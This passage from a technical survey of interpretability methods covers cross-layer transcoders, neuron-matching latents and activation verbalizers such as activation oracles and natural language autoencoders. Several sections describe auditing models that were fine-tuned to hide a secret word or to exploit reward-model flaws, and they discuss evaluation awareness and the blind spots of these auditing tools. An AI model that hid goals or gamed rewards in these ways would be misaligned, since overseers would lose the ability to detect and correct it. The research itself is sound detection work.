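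$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1 when $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has a single neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

The researchers trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on all 16 inputs, and both reconstructed the network perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real second layer does. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of its latents each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The CLT therefore represents the two-step computation as one-step look-ups.

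These latents resemble Olah's memorizing latent, and both of his conditions hold here, since every one of the 16 inputs recurs throughout training. The CLT's sparsity penalty adds a further incentive. For each latent, Ameisen and colleagues use

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\|W_d\|\,a\big)$$

where $a$ is the latent's activity and $\|W_d\|$ is the length of all its decoder directions joined into one long vector.

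For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. Suppose a first-layer latent fires with an activity of 1 and writes $e$ and $g$. If we ignore the tanh, its sparsity penalty is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The CLT still has to produce $i$, and a separate second-layer latent would add a penalty of 1. Letting the first latent write $i$ as well raises its penalty to $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, an increase of only 0.32. The tanh flattens as its input grows, which makes the increase from this shortcut even smaller. In a top-k CLT, the extra writing adds no penalty because only the number of active latents counts.

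One proposed remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder direction separately. In the example, the shortcut's penalty would then be $\sqrt{2} + 1$, the same as for using a second latent, so the shortcut would no longer be favoured. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the CLT distributed its active latents across layers.

Language models provide weaker evidence, because nobody knows their true circuits. On GPT-2 small, the researchers found that a CLT's first layer often had over three times as many active latents as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in each layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the first two layers made nearly all the contributions to the output in a CLT's attribution graphs, while with per-layer transcoders, contributions built up steadily with depth. We would expect both patterns if CLTs skip steps, but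 also if they correctly merge repeated information.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a CLT on a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The CLT has 360 active latents per token, which it can distribute over 36 layers. The third layer received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the early surplus to how easily early latents can write to later layers. But layer 16 received the most, at 14.4, and across layers 5 to 27 the allocation closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct. So the bias towards early layers is present in this model, but it doesn't move most of the computation there.

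A case study from the forum account shows that the choice of tool can change the explanation of a prediction. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT software licence, which contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Per-layer transcoders suggested that the model predicts "sell" partly with general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT's graph contained no counterpart to these latents and suggested that the prediction came from memorization alone.

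The experiment with the invented licence is the best evidence here, because it changed the original model's behaviour on text the model couldn't have memorized. It doesn't establish that the rest of the per-layer graph is correct. The researchers accept that some of the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders, and that the CLT might be right about memorization.

### Faithfulness and new inputs

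In the discussion of the Boolean network, one commenter asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

A simplified version of the shortcut fails this test. Suppose it computes the final answer with four latents, one for each "true" input, such as

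$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

for (1, −1, 1, −1). On the new input (2, −1, 1, 1), the network computes $e = 2$ and then $i = 1$. All four latents in the shortcut give 0. The two mechanisms agree on the 16 training inputs but not on this one.

One of the post's authors replied that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs. Two models might both multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always agree, but an accurate description of one model's method would not describe the other's.

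Such a difference can still be tested by intervening inside the models. Stopping the repeated addition halfway would leave a partial sum, which the other method would not contain. In the Boolean network, setting $e$ and $g$ to 0 after the first layer changes the final answer, but the CLT's account predicts no change, because in that account the answer never depends on them. If "new circumstances" include damage and edits to the network as well as new inputs, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since an account that predicted the results of every such change would leave them little to dispute.

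Jacobian matching provides only part of the evidence that a transcoder computes as the network does. It can show whether the transcoder and the original layer respond differently to small changes in the input. But if they give the same outputs on all inputs near the training data, their Jacobians there are the same too, even if they compute those outputs by different methods.

### A language model with known units

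The toy networks are too simple to show what usually happens in language models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose computational units are known. It has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on any token, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known directions.

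These neurons are also much easier to interpret than those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of them predicted where they fire with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the ordinary model's neurons. One neuron, for example, responds to planning verbs, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on the middle layer, giving each 8,192 latents. For each neuron, they found the latent whose decoder direction was most similar to the neuron's output direction. These are the average cosine similarities:

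| Sparsity rule | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active (as in the network) | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

With the matching rule, the transcoder's reconstruction error was also about a quarter of the SAE's, even though the SAE receives the same vector it has to rebuild and the layer's outputs fit its assumptions exactly. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that imitating a function constrains a tool more than reconstructing an activation does.

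The encoder may also explain part of the gap. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-step encoder can't exactly recover the strengths of more features than there are dimensions. The SAE has to find 8,192 possible directions in a 256-dimensional output. The transcoder instead reads the layer's input. The network computes each neuron's activity from that input in a single linear step, so a one-step encoder can copy the computation exactly.

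The transcoder has almost the same design as the layer it imitates, which also limits how far the result applies. Changing the sparsity rule makes the match less exact, but every version still takes one linear step, selects a few units and adds up their directions. Ordinary MLP layers aren't nearly as sparse, and if their features are spread over many neurons, a transcoder can't recover them by matching one unit to each neuron. Even in this favourable case, the average similarity of 0.709 is well short of full recovery, and the similarity for the neurons' input directions was lower, at 0.564.

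### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched the transcoders of ordinary language models for latents that match individual neurons. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both match those of the same neuron, usually with cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They count a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units.

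They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These are the results for Gemma 3, two-thirds of the way through each model, with dictionaries of about 262,000 latents:

| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The first column rises partly because larger models have more neurons to copy while the dictionary stays the same size. Neuron features are much less common in early layers.

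Shabalin and Piotrowski then measured the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. In the absolute-value example, the memorizing latent would score 0.58 at $p$. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone, while all its other latents together scored about 0.05. Across six Gemma transcoders, the other latents scored around 0.1 in most layers.

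A score of 0.3 is better than it looks, because a few dozen active latents can't reproduce the combined effect of thousands of neurons. Keeping only the same number of the MLP's most active neurons scored just 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers. The low score for the remaining latents is harder to explain this way, because a latent that captured a real feature spread over several neurons should still account for part of how the layer responds to its input.

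Retraining with different seeds gave similar results. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million latents, only 22,000 had a match, and just under half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 units, counting each neuron's two signs separately. In top-k transcoders, many of the other latents also stayed close to their random starting directions, much as the decoder directions did in the frozen-dictionary experiments on SAEs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most latents that still fired had moved far from their starting directions.

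These results can count in favour of transcoders. A transcoder is trained only on a layer's inputs and outputs, never its weights, so if training from different random starts recovers the same neurons, it has found units that exist in the network. Some of these units strongly affect behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, earlier research had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the transcoder latents that match those neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

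They can also count against transcoders, because anyone with access to the network could have read those neurons directly. On 113 tasks of predicting a concept from a single unit, neurons did at least as well as transcoder latents in all eight models tested. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons averaged 0.854 and latents 0.832, where chance is 0.5. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from each layer's most active neurons, adding a trained linear correction. These replacement models reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but their predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to matter little to the model's behaviour.

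The contribution of transcoders is most visible in specific concepts. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired most strongly on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never did. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that each had several meanings, while the transcoder had latents for "red" alone that mixed two to four neurons. Such latents are easier to understand, but a phrase is also a pattern in the text, and even a random network can preserve such patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents these concepts.

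Recovering neurons is clearly a success in the Sparse Transformer because the network was designed around them, but researchers disagree about whether neurons are the right units in an ordinary model. If superposition is common within a layer, a latent that copies a neuron with several meanings matches a real part of the network but does not separate those meanings. A neuron feature does separate them to some extent, since it typically fires only about a third as often as its neuron.

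Shabalin and Piotrowski also did a preliminary check on two public CLTs. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suggest that connections across layers may be unfaithful. However, a latent that correctly summarized computation shared among several layers wouldn't match a single neuron either.

### Checking the graph against the original network

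Since a local replacement model matches the network by construction, Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses. They test these hypotheses by suppressing a group of latents in the original network and checking whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts.

They did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph showed one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the latents for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. The size pathway was mostly unaffected. Suppressing the latents for a last digit of 9 gave 91, though adding 6 to 6 in the last place would have given 92. The results therefore support the separation between pathways better than they support this account of the last-digit arithmetic.

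A broader test on the 18-layer model removed every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect on the second of removing the first. The graph's estimates of influence also predicted effects on the output better than a latent's activity or its direct connection to the output did.

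Part of this agreement is automatic. Suppose the graph shows that latent A activates B, which activates C. With attention held fixed, removing A reduces B's input by almost exactly the amount the graph gives, whether or not the network uses A or B. The effect on C is informative because it depends on how the network's own MLP layers respond.

The choice of layers also affects whether an intervention exposes a false circuit. To remove a latent that writes to several layers, Ameisen and colleagues usually set the MLP outputs over a range of layers and let the network recompute only what comes after. In the Boolean network, suppressing a CLT latent in both layers would remove the final answer, and so appear to confirm the false one-step circuit. Suppressing it only in the first layer would expose the error. The CLT predicts that the answer will survive, because the latent still writes it in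 the second layer, but the real second layer would no longer receive $e$ and $g$ and would output 0. Their case studies typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, a procedure that isn't designed to catch this kind of mistake.

Another test compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole, by making the same change in both and following its effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, even though they reconstructed activations better. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had broadly similar scores for direction, so this test gives no clear reason to prefer either kind.

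Testing latents one at a time can also miss real causes when several latents have the same effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single CLT latent had no effect in most cases, and attributed this to redundancy. On average, only about 185 latents in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect on their own. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppress related latents in groups, and often have to push them well below zero to change the output. This makes effects easier to detect but tests the graph only coarsely, because the graph also predicts each latent's effect at each layer.

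## Decoders that answer in words

Verbalizers describe activations in sentences, so a researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which properties to look for. They are also the most expressive tools for reading a network, because they use a language model's own knowledge. A verbalizer can therefore answer a question about an activation correctly even if the target model never computed the answer.

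### From activations to sentences

| Method | What the verbalizer receives | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | one activation and a sentence to complete | none |
| Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) | a text's activations and a question | known answers, mostly about instructions the target had received |
| Activation oracles | one or more activations and a question | the same, plus classification and prediction of the surrounding text |
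| Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) | one activation and a fixed request for a description | how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description |

Patchscopes relies on two copies of a model using the same internal format. A researcher takes one token's activation from the target and patches it into the verbalizer while the verbalizer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The verbalizer then completes the sentence. If the two models differ, the researcher must first fit a map from one model's activations to the other's.

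LIT patches the activations of every token into the verbalizer and fine-tunes it to answer questions about them. Activation oracles extend this training to more kinds of question. The full mixture of training tasks gave the best results in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test that Karvonen and colleagues tried.

### Three sources of a correct answer

Suppose the target model reads a text about the United States, and a researcher asks a verbalizer which currency the country uses. The answer "dollar" could come from any of three sources:

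- The target retrieved "dollar" as it processed the text, and the activation contains the result.
- The text mentions the dollar, and the verbalizer recovers that part of the text from the activation.
- The verbalizer recovers only the words "United States" and supplies "dollar" from its own knowledge.

Only the first source reveals something that the target worked out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that a researcher can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The data-processing argument implies that activations can't contain more information than the text and the target's weights together. The clearest tests therefore use facts that the target learned in training and that neither the text nor the verbalizer contains.

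### Baselines that read only the text

Li and colleagues began with a benchmark from earlier verbalizer studies. Its questions cover six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. They used the same model as target and verbalizer, and compared it with a baseline that received the original text and the question but no activations. These are the average accuracies:

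| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The averages for Llama are equal, but LIT was significantly better than the baseline on athletes' sports and positions and significantly worse on the countries that foods come from. LIT's training in giving short answers may have helped, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

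A verbalizer doesn't receive the text, so the baseline would be unfair if activations preserved little of it. To check this, the researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which averaged 0.64 across the six categories, compared with 0.61 for LIT at the same layer. The researchers state that this inversion method always wins at this layer, but their table has LIT ahead on athletes' sports and positions. With a single token's activation, the reconstructions were much poorer, and the best average was about 0.3.

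Inversion is therefore enough to explain LIT's average score, although the experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way. Another result suggests that LIT can't score well without recovering the text. When Ministral served as the verbalizer for Llama's activations, LIT scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six categories. Ministral could answer about two-thirds of these questions when given the text, so it had probably failed to recover what the text was about from the activations.

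### Facts that only one model has learned

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset about invented people, to separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. In the basic version, these facts fit stereotypes suggested by the person's name. A shuffled version breaks that link, and a fantasy version uses made-up names and answers. The researchers fine-tuned a target model on biographies and interviews of these people, then applied verbalizers that had not been trained on this data.

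On the fantasy version, LIT and Patchscopes scored 0.00 for all six attributes. On the shuffled version, LIT never exceeded 0.08. Patchscopes reached 0.27 on board games, probably by luck, since there are few well-known board games and the scoring gave it one attempt per layer of the verbalizer. When the verbalizers read a target that had learned the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original stereotypes more often than they matched the shuffled facts.

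Next, the researchers fine-tuned the verbalizer on a larger set of fantasy facts and tested it on two targets, one that had learned the facts and one that had not. Averaged over the six attributes, the accuracies were:

| Verbalizer that has learned the facts | Target has learned them | Target has not |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The last column works like a control task for probes. The target can't have learned the answers, so any correct answer must come from the tool or from guessing. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives a kind of selectivity, which is −0.03 for LIT and −0.02 for Patchscopes. By this measure, the target's knowledge contributed nothing. PersonaQA also allows the opposite test, in which only the target has learned the facts, so a correct answer is evidence that the verbalizer read them from the activations.

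The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. To succeed on the fantasy version, a verbalizer would have to spell out invented words that it had never seen. A linear probe averaged only 0.25 on the larger set, where each attribute had at most ten possible values, so the activations may also have contained little information about the answers. Guessing among so few values could explain part of the verbalizers' scores too. But the verbalizers also did badly on the shuffled version, which doesn't require spelling invented words.

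### Recovering a hidden word

Other experiments show that verbalizers can sometimes recover information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original model, so they couldn't have learned the secret words in training. Given activations from prompts that didn't mention the word, an oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

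Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, repeated this test with four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method. They took activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt, before the target had written any hints. Without activations, an oracle would receive the same input for all 20 words, so it couldn't be right more than 5% of the time. The oracles were right 22% to 43% of the time when they wrote answers freely, and 53% to 65% when the researchers scored each of the 20 words and took the most probable. Neither the text nor the oracles' own knowledge can explain these results.

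In most of their wrong free-text answers, the oracles wrote "secret" or "password", often copying a word from the question, or wrote nothing, rather than giving another word from the list. In a third to a half of these cases, scoring the 20 candidates still identified the right word. The oracles had therefore extracted more from the activations than their written answers showed. However, an auditor looking for an unknown problem has no list of candidates to score.

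An auditor also needs to know which answers to trust, and an oracle's stated confidence doesn't help. Torrielli and colleagues measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The oracles' stated confidence scored 0.40 to 0.53, and one oracle gave 100% confidence almost every time. Agreement among twenty answers to the same question scored 0.72 to 0.89. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a similar benefit on the secret-word task. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time, but when at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened in only about a fifth of cases, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time.

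### Better oracles and new blind spots

*Building Better Activation Oracles* also tries to make text inversion less useful during training. Another language model splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from the activations. Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the score on the paper's new benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. Reading several layers, training on the target's own writing and injecting the activations more strongly brought the score to 0.435.

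One AObench test gives the oracle activations for identical tokens that followed different text, and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. An oracle that recovered only those tokens would fail, but one that recovered the preceding text could still pass, so the test rules out only the simplest kind of inversion.

Two other findings limit what the improved oracles show. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. The researchers also trained a model on the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They ran this baseline only once, early in the project, and don't treat it as strong evidence. The baseline is demanding because a copy of the target that reads the same text can compute the same activations itself. It couldn't do this if fine-tuning had taught only the target a secret.

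Since an oracle trained on one model may misread another, it seems natural to train it on the fine-tuned target itself. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They fine-tuned models to hide one of five words and trained an oracle on each model's activations. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the hiding task, the results were:

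| Oracle's training activations | Hidden word recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| From the original model | 94% |
| From a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| From a model hiding the same word | 35% |

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word it was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" had trouble finding "leaf" but could still find "moon", and the other oracle showed the reverse pattern. Linear probes could still decode the missing word from the oracle's internal states, so the oracle had received the information but failed to report it. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to name the word.

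A plausible explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in every training activation, whatever the right answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The experiments used one base model and five words, so the effect may not generalize. But they show that a powerful tool can miss information that a simple probe finds. A verbalizer's failure to mention a feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature is absent.

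### Natural language autoencoders

A question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model has identified a user as Russian, an oracle can simply guess "yes". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published NLAs in May 2026 as a way to avoid such cues. An NLA uses the same prompt for every activation. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor, a copy of the target cut off after the layer that produced $h$, reads only the description and outputs a vector $R(z)$. Ordinary training moves $R(z)$ closer to $h$, while reinforcement learning gives the verbalizer the reward

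$$r(h, z) = -\|h - R(z)\|_2^2$$

This reward doesn't require readable English. In early runs without the initial training on Claude's summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Claude wrote those summaries by imagining what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each text. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the summaries' style. The fluent, explanatory tone of the descriptions therefore comes from Claude's summaries and not from the activations.

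Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

They also checked several findings by other methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half of the completions then switched to the new rhyme. This could have happened just because the edit promoted the word "mouse". Another experiment avoids that problem. The model tended to give even numbers when its instructions rewarded them, although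 the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. (The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

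The most ambitious test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. AI agents with an NLA could identify this root cause without access to the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the Oxford study. SAEs didn't reliably help the agents.

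This is good evidence that NLAs are useful for audits, but weaker evidence that the descriptions came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the study too. However, an NLA trained on a later layer, where earlier research had found no feature for reward-model bias, didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activations did matter.

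### Identifying an activation and describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is true. A description $z$ affects the reward only through $R(z)$, the vector the reconstructor produces from it, so a true and a false description that produce the same vector receive the same reward.

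Their example is a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, someone could replace the rest with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction would be almost as good. The reconstruction score therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, but changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour could.

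A false sentence can even help reconstruction. Suppose a verbalizer writes "the text mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it learns to turn the sentence into a typical activation for such passages. The reconstructor then produces a good reconstruction from the sentence even for passages that never mention the king.

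Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the truth of a claim affects the reconstructor's error by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect the same order if the reconstructor responded only to how close a claim is to the subject of the text. The test also didn't cover claims about what the model was doing, because all the deleted claims were about the text.

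One reply is that changing "reward" to "penalty", and similar edits, changed the model's behaviour, so the wording must correspond to something real. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words select a state that affects the output, but argue that the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. They make a similar point about evaluation awareness. More of the NLA descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test when it was being tested, and fewer did when researchers made the prompts more realistic. A state that tracked how artificial the prompts looked would produce the same pattern.

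Their argument doesn't show that most descriptions are false, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means. But for a hidden goal in a real model, there may be no independent evidence to check the description against. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the claim and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, researchers can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model and test the claim's predictions.

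### Confabulation during training

Claims about the text are easier to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more accurate about broad themes than about specific details, and more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased. Their index, which combines the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects, rose with explained variance (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One description of a text giving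 a musician's real name correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but gave three different invented names.

These figures may overstate the problem, because a correct claim about the model's processing could count as unsupported if the text didn't confirm it. The descriptions also contained enough information for a judge who saw nothing else to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

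Lek and colleagues also show that the reconstruction reward can ignore useful information. If $H$ and the prediction $u$ both have length 1, then $\|H - u\|^2 = 2 - 2\,H \cdot u$. The lowest possible average error for a given description is therefore

$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the mean is zero with or without it, so the best possible error stays at 2.

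Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), the original could equally well be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and "horizontal" now settles the question. The verbalizer's reward measures how much its description helps to remove noise at many different levels. These are the results in per cent, where classification means inferring properties of the text from the description alone:

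| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: NLA | Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy: NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA confabulates less and is about as informative on this measure, though its descriptions became slightly less useful for predicting the target's behaviour in two of the three models. Most of its claims still lack support in the text. The calculation explains why the new reward captures more information, but not why it reduces false claims. The reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

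In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested whether longer training makes NLAs better at auditing. On Qwen3-8B, every score improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving and the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words, but they got worse at naming a plausible method behind a maths answer that the model gave without written reasoning, and at identifying when a passage of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction may crowd out information more useful to an auditor.

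An NLA can improve its reconstruction by quoting the text, without explaining anything. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached an explained variance of 0.64. An NLA that read activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its longest verbatim quotations averaged 11 tokens. A good reconstruction score can therefore come largely from the text.

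The same study has some of the best evidence that NLA descriptions reveal things a model can't report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a blogger's age, a writer's native language or the period of a book from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 could identify these traits much more accurately by reading the text, so the information was there. The verbalizer may have made some of the inferences itself, since its training could have made it better at drawing them.

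NLAs did less well on questions about how the model would behave under different conditions. In one test, they were used to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor richer input improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related study in which NLAs and other activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer.

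They also tried rewarding truth directly by having a language model score the claims it could check. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. Adding it only for the last 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, except for lower sensitivity to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. Claims about the model's inner state received neither reward nor penalty, because the scoring model could not check them.
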